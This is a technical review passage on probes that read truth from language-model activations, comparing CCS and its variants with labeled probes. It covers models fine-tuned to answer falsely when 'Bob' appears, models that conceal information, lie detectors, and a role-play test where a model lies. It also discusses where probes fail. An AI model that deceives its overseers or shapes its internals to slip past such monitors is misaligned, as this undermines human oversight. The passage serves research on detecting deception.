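A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of *M*, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by *w*<sup>T</sup> shows that the objective at an eigenvector equals λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. One standard calculation finds it, without a random starting point or the risk of stopping at a poor solution. The sign ambiguity remains because −*w* solves the equation whenever *w* does. EleutherAI used labeled examples to choose the sign.

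In the invented example, the weights determine which direction scores higher. CRC weights variance and negative covariance equally, so the unrelated direction scores 8 and truth scores 4. If we multiply the negative covariance by four, truth scores 2 + 8 = 10 and the unrelated direction still scores 8.

The team tested many combinations of weights on the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues. They trained the probes on easy questions that the models answered truthfully and tested them on harder ones with the name "Bob", which makes these models answer wrongly. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over all layers and datasets:

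| Method | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best weights | 0.648 |
| Difference in means (supervision term only) | 0.63 |
| CRC (variance and negative covariance, equally weighted) | 0.611 |

EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The best weights beat the difference in means by less than 0.02, and the team chose them by looking at these same scores, so the true lead may be smaller. At the earliest informative layer, which an experimenter would be more likely to use, nearly all combinations that included the variance term at full weight did well.

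The ranking of the four terms surprised the team. Variance turned out to be important, although they had considered it unprincipled because nothing about truth requires a large spread. Negative covariance, the term that expresses the logic of CCS, lowered the average over all layers. Invariance may have helped slightly, and supervision helped no more than variance did.

The test may have put the method at a disadvantage. The fine-tuning that gave the models their quirks covered the end of the question, but the contrast pairs required activations at the answer, which the fine-tuning had not prepared the models for.

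How the team combined scores mattered more than the weights. They reported that taking the difference between the scores of each pair, then averaging it over the different wordings, had a large effect on performance. They also used LEACE, which erases chosen information from activations, to remove traces of which wording and member of the pair an activation came from.

### Consistency relative to variance

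In 2025, Schouten and Bloem arrived at a different eigenvector problem by asking what consistency should mean. They argued that a direction should count as consistent only if the two copies' scores cancel more than expected from their size. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, both copies score close to zero, so their scores cancel almost perfectly, but this cancellation is meaningless.

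They expressed this in two ways. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) subtracts the variances of the two separate scores from the variance of their difference. By the identity above, Var(*A* − *B*) − Var(*A*) − Var(*B*) equals −2Cov(*A*, *B*), so DRC keeps the consistency part of CRC and drops the rest. Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) instead divides the variance of the difference by the sum of the separate variances. In the invented example, DRC scores truth at 2, the shared property at −2 and the unrelated one at 0, while RRC scores them at 2, 0 and 1. Both rank truth highest, whereas CRC ranked the unrelated property highest.

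They compared these methods with CCS and CRC on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the lowest, median and highest of 30 random starts for CCS:

| Dataset and token | CCS | CRC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, period | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon, period | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB, answer | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
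| RTE, period | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |
| COPA, answer | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

DRC and RRC avoid CRC's failures at the period, and they match CCS wherever CCS is reliable. On the datasets where CCS's result depends on its starting point, their accuracy falls between that of its worst and best runs. They therefore make the result repeatable but not more accurate on hard tasks.

The list of eigenvalues may be their more useful result, because it shows how consistent every direction is. On the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was well above the others, as expected if the pairs differ in only one way. On COPA two stood out, and on SNLI the values were spread more evenly. The spread was widest on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. An experimenter can therefore get a warning of faulty pairs without any labels, which neither the CCS loss nor the accuracy of a single probe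 provides.

Researchers can also use the list to separate several features. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about which country a city is in, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second tracked whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third tracked whether it contained "not". Mixing up the first two would produce a probe that fails on negated statements.

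EleutherAI found negative covariance harmful, while Schouten and Bloem found it was enough on its own. Differences between their tests could explain this. Schouten and Bloem read one middle layer and tested on the same kind of text they had trained on, whereas EleutherAI averaged over all layers and tested on prompts where the model answers falsely. EleutherAI's test is closer to the purpose of these probes, but the differences in its results were small.

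### CCS-Lib

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues published an improved version of CCS in *CCS-Lib*, a package whose design dates from 2023. This version trains the probe faster by using the LBFGS optimizer instead of Adam. LBFGS estimates the loss's curvature from its recent steps, which suits small problems such as fitting one linear probe. The package also adds the Platt scaling described earlier, which is meant to determine the probe's sign. Its default method is VINC, which is VINC-S without the supervision term. For comparison, the package also fits logistic regression to the same activations.

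These changes make CCS more convenient, but they don't change which feature is most prominent in the activations. There is therefore little reason to expect them to help on a dataset like COPA, where that feature isn't truth. Neither change is specific to autoregressive models, although the package runs on them and its documentation uses three sizes of GPT-2 as an example.

### Unbalanced answers

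CCS also depends on "Yes" and "No" (or the equivalent) being the right answer equally often, which experimenters cannot check without labels. This was true of every dataset in the first test. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that the method can fail when it isn't true. The failure comes from the step that subtracts the average of each set of copies to remove the effect of the added word.

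Suppose that one coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that "Yes" is right for 90 percent of the questions. The "Yes" copies then average 0.8 and the "No" copies −0.8. After the subtraction, a question whose answer is "Yes" has the values 0.2 and −0.2, a difference of only 0.4. A question whose answer is "No" has −1.8 and 1.8, a difference of −3.6. The same calculation for other proportions gives:

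| Share of questions with the answer "Yes" | Difference when the answer is "Yes" | Difference when the answer is "No" | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | no such questions | 0 |

Imbalance lowers the variance, so truth becomes less prominent and another feature can more easily take its place. It also leaves most of the questions close to zero, where a small irrelevant difference can reverse the answer. Angsten and Hays drew an example with three questions, one of which had the answer "Yes". One of the three pairs flipped, so even a probe that had found the exact direction of truth would score 66.7 percent.

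They then unbalanced some of the original datasets by removing examples. On IMDB, accuracy and AUROC declined considerably once the split reached 20 to 80. On RTE, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10 to 90. CCS was surprisingly robust to imbalance on some datasets.

Imbalance can't explain GPT-J's low score, because Burns and colleagues balanced the answers for all their models. But imbalance limits CCS even on models where it works. Angsten and Hays gave the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic. The answer should nearly always be "no", and balancing such a dataset requires already knowing the answers.

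A newer test on Llama 3.1 shows that this account is incomplete. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) trained CCS and CRC on solutions to school math problems and varied the share of correct solutions from 0 to 100 percent. When all the solutions were correct, both methods did much worse than with balanced data. When all were incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better. From the table above, we would expect equal damage at both extremes. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how wrong they look to the model, which would leave some variation along the direction of truth after the subtraction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

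Their second task, which was closer to real monitoring, was to distinguish safe sequences of ten computer commands from sequences that downloaded and ran malware. On Llama 3.1 8B, CCS reached an AUROC of about 0.75 with balanced training data. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them exceeded 0.75 on either the 8B or the 70B model. A probe trained only on labeled comparisons of numbers, instead of this unbalanced data, reached 0.87 on the 70B model and 0.67 on the 8B model.

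### Adding labels, combining probes and removing distractions

Canavan and colleagues also tried to repair CCS by adding labels for an easier task. They trained a probe to minimize the CCS loss on the unlabeled hard questions and a supervised loss on the labeled easy ones. They hoped the first loss would find features that matter in the hard questions and the second would rule out features unrelated to truth. Another idea was to combine up to 256 random directions or principal components, giving each a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the majority.

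To test these methods, they added distractions to the math problems. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. All the methods except the combinations of principal components sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The combined methods sometimes did better than the originals, but none was reliable across the tests.

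Cluster-Norm did not appreciably help against the professor's answer. In the tests by Laurito and colleagues, it had also helped less against Alice's opinion than against random words. Sorting the pairs into clusters may work better for a random word that changes little else than for an opinion that the model has to relate to the solution.

The same limit applies to methods that don't use probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced one that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To find the method's limits, the paper defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method failed because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with how a language model represents the quality of a poem.

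### Encoders and decoders in a later comparison

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) compared architectures directly in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They used the standard CCS loss to train probes on 16 models to separate harmful statements from safe ones. They wanted to diagnose the models, not to improve CCS, and added two measures of whether a probe's scores for a statement and its opposite are compatible.

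The median accuracy of encoder and decoder layers differed by only 0.009, though results for decoders varied more from layer to layer. The similar medians are not enough to conclude that CCS no longer has a problem with autoregressive models. The layer counts indicate that this comparison covered only the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and only 19 percent of the layers in that group reached 62.5 percent accuracy. When most layers of both kinds are close to chance, their medians will be similar whether or not the architecture matters.

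The seven larger models, all autoregressive versions of Llama 3 8B or Gemma, provide better evidence. Accuracy reached 62.5 percent in 52 percent of their layers and 75 percent in 28 percent. Versions with instruction training did better and varied less. Sadiekh and colleagues had no large encoders for comparison, and detecting whether a statement is harmful is different from detecting whether it is true. Still, the unmodified objective worked on many layers of these models, which suggests that size and training helped CCS more than the repairs did.

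### Which changes helped

The clearest gain is reliability. An eigenvector method gives the same answer every time, and DRC and RRC also avoid CRC's failures at the period. They are a better starting point than the original CCS for a new experiment on an autoregressive model, mainly because their eigenvalues can reveal faulty pairs without labels. Accuracy gains were small or limited to particular distractions.

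Hardly any of these repairs are specific to autoregressive models. VINC-S, DRC, RRC and the changes in *CCS-Lib* all operate on two sets of activations that the model has already computed, and they would work the same way on activations from DeBERTa. A causal mask has its effect earlier, while the model computes the activations. Their content depends on the token, the layer and the text before the question, and multi-shot context is the only change described here that affects how they are computed.

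## Probes trained with labels, and tests on models taught to give wrong answers

When CCS fails on an autoregressive model, the activations may contain no usable judgment about the answer, or CCS may have failed to find it. A probe trained with correct labels can help distinguish these cases. On GPT-J, the labeled probe reached 78.1 percent accuracy and CCS reached 61.7, so CCS missed much of the usable information in the activations. But the labeled probe had learned each task from hundreds of examples just like the test questions, and people don't have such labels for the questions where they most need a probe. A stricter test is to train a probe where the model answers correctly and apply it where the model answers wrongly.

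### Logistic regression and difference in means

Logistic regression, the usual probe trained with labels, has the same form as a CCS probe and differs only in its loss. If the probe's output is *p*, the loss is −log *p* for a true statement and −log(1 − *p*) for a false one, averaged over the training examples. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the statement is true and 2.30 if it is false.

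A difference-in-means probe needs no training loop. Its weights are the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones:

*w* = *μ*<sub>true</sub> − *μ*<sub>false</sub>

The two methods can find different directions even on clean data, as Marks and Tegmark explained in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Suppose that activations have two coordinates. Truth moves the activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves it by (2, 2) when present and (−2, −2) when absent:

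| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, feature present | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, feature absent | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, feature present | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, feature absent | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so difference in means finds the direction of truth exactly. It still misclassifies two of the four statements, because the unrelated feature also affects the first coordinate. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), along which the unrelated feature cancels out, and classifies all four correctly. But pushing an activation along (1, −1) changes the unrelated feature as well as truth. This may be why the best-separating direction worked poorly when Sadeghi and Becker used it to change a model's answers.

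A correction makes difference in means a better classifier by multiplying *w* by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, computed after subtracting each group's average from its activations. In the example, this rotates (1, 0) toward (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark applied the correction only to test data like the training data, where the unrelated feature should vary in the same way.

### Models that err for Bob

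For the stricter test, Mallen and colleagues needed models that represent the right answer but give a wrong one. They made them by fine-tuning eight autoregressive models: six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained a separate copy for each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. With the name "Alice" in the prompt, a quirky model learned to answer correctly. With "Bob", it learned to follow a rule that is often wrong:

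| Dataset | Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is the stated sum right? | whether it equals the true sum with 1 added to the first digit |
| Hemisphere | Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | whether its longitude is above zero |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Sentiment | Is the review positive or negative? | whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
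| Authors | Did this person write the book? | whether the first name is right |

So for Bob, "23 + 45 = 78" is true and "23 + 45 = 68" is false. The other seven datasets covered capitals, city populations, science questions, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and addition modulo 113.

The researchers called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". Difficulty depended on the size of the numbers in arithmetic questions and on population in questions about cities, since a model is likely to know less about a small town. In the main experiment, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check only the answers to simple questions, and the model answers those truthfully but may answer the rest falsely.

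The researchers compared seven kinds of probe. Three use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any answer. The other four, including CCS and CRC, use the activations at the answer token in both members of a contrast pair. The fairest comparison for CCS is therefore logistic regression on contrast pairs, which concatenates the two activations and is trained on labels. The researchers used the earliest-informative-layer rule described above to choose the layer.

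### How much of the gap a probe recovers

An AUROC is hard to judge without knowing how well a probe could have done, so Mallen and colleagues reported the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC<sub>floor</sub>) / (AUROC<sub>ceiling</sub> − AUROC<sub>floor</sub>)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, measured against the truth. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. Both probes read the last layer. On hard questions, the floor had an average AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, so it recovered (0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26/0.34, or about 0.76, of the gap. The published value is 0.75 because the researchers rounded only at the end.

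The last column of this table converts each PGR back into an approximate AUROC:

| Probe | PGR | AUROC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Difference in means, last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression, last prompt token | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CRC | 0.54 | 0.71 |
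| CRC trained on all questions | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS trained on all questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |

Teaching the models to answer wrongly removed almost nothing from their activations that a linear probe could use, so the activations were not the main obstacle. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 in the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. These models apply a causal mask to every token, so the result also shows that the mask doesn't prevent them from representing an answer they don't give.

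Overall, CCS recovered more than half of the gap, but less than logistic regression on the same activations. It recovered much less on inference (0.35 against 0.86) and the hemisphere questions (0.52 against 0.92), about the same on sentiment (0.93 against 0.92), and more on subtraction (0.59 against 0.49). The first tests of CCS also found that it did well on sentiment and poorly on inference.

The supposed advantage of CCS and CRC is that they don't need labels for training, so they can train directly on Bob's hard questions. The last two rows show the results when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, from both characters and of every difficulty, and used correct labels only to choose the sign. The PGR of CCS fell from 0.54 to 0.15, and Mallen and colleagues concluded that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". One possible reason is that the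 name in the prompt gave CCS another prominent way to divide the pairs, as the random words "Banana" and "Shed" did in the work of Farquhar and colleagues. The experiment did not test this.

PGR is easy to misread on single datasets. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, which is close to the average floor but far above the floor of 0.26 on squaring. Since the ceiling there is 0.82, guessing would recover (0.5 − 0.26)/(0.82 − 0.26) = 0.43 of the gap. On the authors dataset, the floor and ceiling were both about 0.64, so the denominator was tiny and CCS got a PGR of −14.59. The averages in the table are safer because the researchers averaged the AUROC values before dividing.

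Part of the loss comes from training on easy questions and testing on hard ones. When the probes trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and were tested on all of Bob's, logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 0.89 of the gap and CCS recovered 0.66.

### One template, many templates, and a standard frame

The main experiment used one template per dataset. For Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues also tried assigning each question one of ten or more templates at random, with different styles and sentence structures. In a third version, they put the varied text inside a standard frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives the PGR for each:

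| Probe | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference in means, last prompt token | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| CCS trained on all questions | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| CRC trained on all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

Mixing the templates made the unsupervised methods fail but barely affected the labeled ones. The ceiling fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the information was still there. Different templates add variation unrelated to truth, which a method that looks for prominent differences can pick up. Burns and colleagues had also trained one probe on many templates, but they subtracted a separate average for each template. Mallen and colleagues instead erased linear traces of which answer the text ended in, which would not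 remove differences between templates.

The standard frame restored most of the performance CCS had lost, even though the text inside the frame still varied. The frame gives every prompt the same ending and asks the model to judge the statement. Asking for a judgment may matter as much as the shared ending, since Laurito and colleagues found that an instruction to be literal also helped the unsupervised probes in Mistral. These are single figures for one base model, so small differences between the cells mean little, but a fall from 0.67 to −0.01 is large enough to take seriously.

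### Probes that follow the false output

A probe trained on truthful answers may track the model's upcoming output instead of the truth, and probes trained with labels in later layers sometimes matched Bob's wrong answers.

Mallen and colleagues found that CCS and CRC rarely did this. Across models and layers, a CCS probe that scored well on Alice's easy questions also tended to score well on Bob's hard ones. This relationship was much weaker for labeled probes, so someone with labels only for easy questions can predict more reliably how a CCS probe will do elsewhere. But many CCS probes score poorly even on the easy questions. The researchers suggested looking for a labeled method that, like CCS and CRC, tends to ignore the false output.

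They also tried to detect when a model's answer shouldn't be trusted, without saying what the right answer is. For each question, they collected the scores of the probes at every layer into a vector *x*. They estimated the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and then measured how unusual a new question was by its distance

√((*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *μ*))

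With logistic regression, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94. With CCS probes the average was 0.90, so CCS was far more useful for detecting changed behavior than for finding the right answer. The method may partly detect the name "Bob". But the AUROC was lower on datasets where the models answered similarly for both characters, which suggests that the method mostly detects the change in behavior.

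### CCS as a baseline in 2026

Newer autoregressive models appear in Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, who compared CCS with a labeled probe and with their own method. They used TruthfulQA, a set of quirky models, and 400 scenarios in which a model may conceal something. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the labeled probe where they reported it:

| Model | TruthfulQA: CCS / labeled | Quirky models: CCS / labeled | Concealment: CCS / labeled |
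|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.2 / 68.4 | 76.8 / 71.3 | 67.3 / 62.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.5 / 72.1 | 81.2 / 75.6 | 72.1 / not given |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 / not given | 74.3 / not given | 65.9 / 60.8 |

CCS beats the labeled probe in every comparison, the reverse of the earlier ranking, but these results are weak evidence. The paper doesn't report which contrast pairs or layer CCS used, and those choices can determine whether CCS works at all. It also reports an average of 78.5 percent for CCS, but the nine CCS figures in its table average 73.6 percent.

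The method Park and colleagues propose scores higher still, at 79.6 to 87.4 percent. It searches for internal features that respond to the correct answer, keeps those that make the model more likely to give it, and then strengthens them. But the method takes the correct answer to each question as an input, so its scores can't show how well it would reveal an answer the experimenter doesn't know.

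### What a taught error can stand for

Quirky models are convenient because the experimenter knows the right answer, knows the rule behind the wrong one, and can check that the activations still contain the right one. They are also a reasonable stand-in for models trained on data where the errors occur with recognizable kinds of prompts. Mallen and colleagues gave the example of a model fine-tuned on code, some of which has security holes. The model might learn to write insecure code whenever the prompt looks like the bad examples, and a probe trained on code that people have checked might detect this.

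The resemblance to a model that conceals something is weaker. "Bob" marks every prompt on which the model will err, and the model may have learned little more than to err when it sees that name. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, which adds only a small correction to the existing weights. This may have left the original representation of truth intact while changing how the model turns it into an answer. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the PGR of logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 0.76 to 0.69, while that of CCS rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

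Four of the datasets have a further ambiguity. The prompt asks, for example, whether Bob *thinks* that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. A model that gives Bob's wrong answer is then arguably answering the question correctly and not saying anything false.

The test doesn't cover one important case, in which a model always relies on something other than truth, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault example, and the two differ only on questions people can't check. Alice's easy questions would then give the probe no truthful behavior to learn from. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged this and left it to future work.

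Later studies suggest that this difference matters. *Did you lie*, an evaluation of lie detectors, required test models to verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and concluded that most existing purpose-trained models don't meet this standard. Every activation-based detector did much worse on 13 new models built to meet it than on models prompted to lie. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which probes were ineffective on a model that had learned its bad behavior from an imperfect reward signal. Success on quirky models is therefore better evidence that the information survives training than that a probe will find it in a model trained less artificially.

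### The word "not"

A probe trained with labels can also fail on a model that has not been taught to give wrong answers. The best-known case began with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which argued that a model can predict the next token better if it represents truth. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a statement that this is a misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" may be followed by a sentence about other planets.

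Writing one token at a time can also lead a model to make statements that it could recognize as false afterward. "Pluto is the smallest" is a likely opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true endings can follow it. GPT-4 wrongly completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system".

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7B and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B, both autoregressive. The same kind of probe reached 54 percent on BERT, an encoder-only model. This suggests that the wording alone did not reveal which statements were true. BERT is older and much smaller, so the result doesn't show whether such probes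 work on encoders in general.

Nearly all of these statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B and added "not". In the second column of results below, the probes had seen no negated statements in training. In the third, they had seen negated statements about companies, along with the original, affirmative version of every test statement. The figures are accuracies in percent on scientific facts:

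| Layer (of 60) | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

An accuracy of 37 percent is worse than guessing, so the probes had learned something that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not".

CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann built contrast pairs from a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The loss fell as low as 0.003, compared with 0.20 for a probe that ignores its input, but accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 percent. At layer 56, the probe's average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so it was detecting the word "not".

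Subtracting each set's average should have prevented this. After the subtraction, the average score *w·h + b* equals *b* in both sets, so a linear probe can't rate nearly all affirmative statements high and nearly all negated ones low. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so they could use differences other than the average. Accuracy was similarly poor in the other variants tested, so the hidden layer is probably not the whole explanation. The probes also read only the last eighth of the network, which is an unpromising place to look in a model without chat training.

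### The conceptual objection

Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that better data would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection was that neither labels nor consistency can single out truth. Labels require statements that people can classify with confidence, and those statements are usually also commonly believed, easy to look up and acceptable to say. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would pass every test built from such statements.

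Consistency doesn't help, because any claim and its denial have probabilities that add up to one. Let *A* be "the statement is true and commonly believed". Its denial is "the statement is false or not commonly believed", and

Pr(*A*) + Pr(not *A*) = 1

just as for truth itself. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues later made a similar point about the CCS loss for arbitrary properties.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not report what the model believes. If your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, you can forecast the market by reversing them. Your forecasts contain his information, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopted three conditions from the philosopher Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the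 pattern to be wrong. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), drew on decision theory and formal epistemology to propose conditions for calling a representation belief-like.

Accuracy tests the first condition only. The second requires changing the activations and seeing whether the model's answers change too.

### Linear structure in larger models

Marks and Tegmark answered much of the empirical criticism in experiments on Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used short, unambiguous statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, and included their negations or opposites.

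They first located the relevant activations. They asked the model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then replaced single activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Apart from those at the city name and the final prediction, the replacements that pushed the model toward "TRUE" were at the last word of the statement and the period after it. They trained their probes there, at layer 15 for the 13B model.

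True and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the two larger models when plotted along their top two principal components. The direction of separation sometimes differed between types of statement. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. Statements about cities and the negations of those statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model's early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and in the same direction later still.

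Probes trained with labels carried over better to other topics when the model was larger and when the training data paired statements with their opposites. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly, whether the method was logistic regression, difference in means or CCS. So CCS did work on autoregressive models when it used short statements, pairs of opposites and activations from a middle layer.

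The researchers also checked whether the probes detected likely text instead of true text. Likely text is often true, but with negation it tends to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likely text tends to be false.

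To test whether the model used these directions, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the resulting change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. If this difference is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises −0.6 to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. These are the effects on Spanish translations for probes trained on cities and their negations:

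| Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three probes classified the translations about equally well, but difference in means had by far the largest effect on the 13B model. CCS roughly matched logistic regression, so training without labels was not an obvious disadvantage here.

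These results partly meet the condition of use. They don't resolve the rest of the conceptual objection, because the statements were simple and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark said that they could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### Two directions instead of one

Why does a probe trained on affirmative statements do worse than guessing on negated ones? Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One, *t*<sub>G</sub>, points from false to true for every kind of statement. The other, *t*<sub>P</sub>, does so only for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones. They approximated each activation as

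*h* ≈ *μ* + *τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τpt*<sub>P</sub>

where *μ* is the average activation for that topic and sentence form, *τ* is 1 for true and −1 for false, and *p* is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Ordinary least squares gives the two directions from labeled examples.

The table applies this to four statements. The last two columns show the scores of a probe that counts both directions equally and of one that gives *t*<sub>P</sub> double weight:

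| Statement | Along *t*<sub>G</sub> (*τ*) | Along *t*<sub>P</sub> (*τp*) | Equal weights | *t*<sub>P</sub> doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On affirmative statements, the two directions always agree, so a probe trained on those alone can't separate them and mixes both. With equal weights it can't classify negated statements, and with more weight on *t*<sub>P</sub> it classifies them backward, as happened on LLaMA 30B.

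The *t*<sub>P</sub> column is 1 whenever Paris appears with France, whatever the sentence claims about them. This also suggests that the direction may represent "close association", which Marks and Tegmark had already proposed as a feature that would agree with truth in affirmative statements and disagree with it in negated ones.

The formula has a consequence for CCS. Suppose that the members of a contrast pair name different countries and both are affirmative. After the averages are gone, they are *τ*(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) and −*τ*(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>). Both directions satisfy the consistency condition, and CCS may find a mixture that fails on negated statements. If instead the members differ in the word "not", they are

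*τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τt*<sub>P</sub> and −*τt*<sub>G</sub> + *τt*<sub>P</sub>

The *t*<sub>P</sub> part is the same for a statement and its negation, so it cancels in the difference, leaving 2*τt*<sub>G</sub>. CCS should therefore find the general direction when trained on such pairs. The failure on LLaMA 30B must have come from something the formula omits, such as the choice of layer or the nonlinear probe.

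Bürger and colleagues used pairs of this kind when they compared CCS with logistic regression and their own method, TTPD. TTPD scores a statement along *t*<sub>G</sub> and adjusts the cutoff according to whether the statement is negated. It also multiplies the score by the square root of the number of tokens, because longer statements separate less. All three methods read layer 12 of the chat version of Llama 3 8B, at the final period. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs:

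| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 82.3 ± 5.6 |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 3.6 |
| The model's own lies in role-play | 95 ± 2 | 79 ± 8 | 73 ± 12 |

CCS learned a direction that handled both affirmative and negated statements, but less accurately and much less predictably than the methods trained with labels. In the role-play test, the model played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The test contained only 104 clear replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand into lies and truthful answers.

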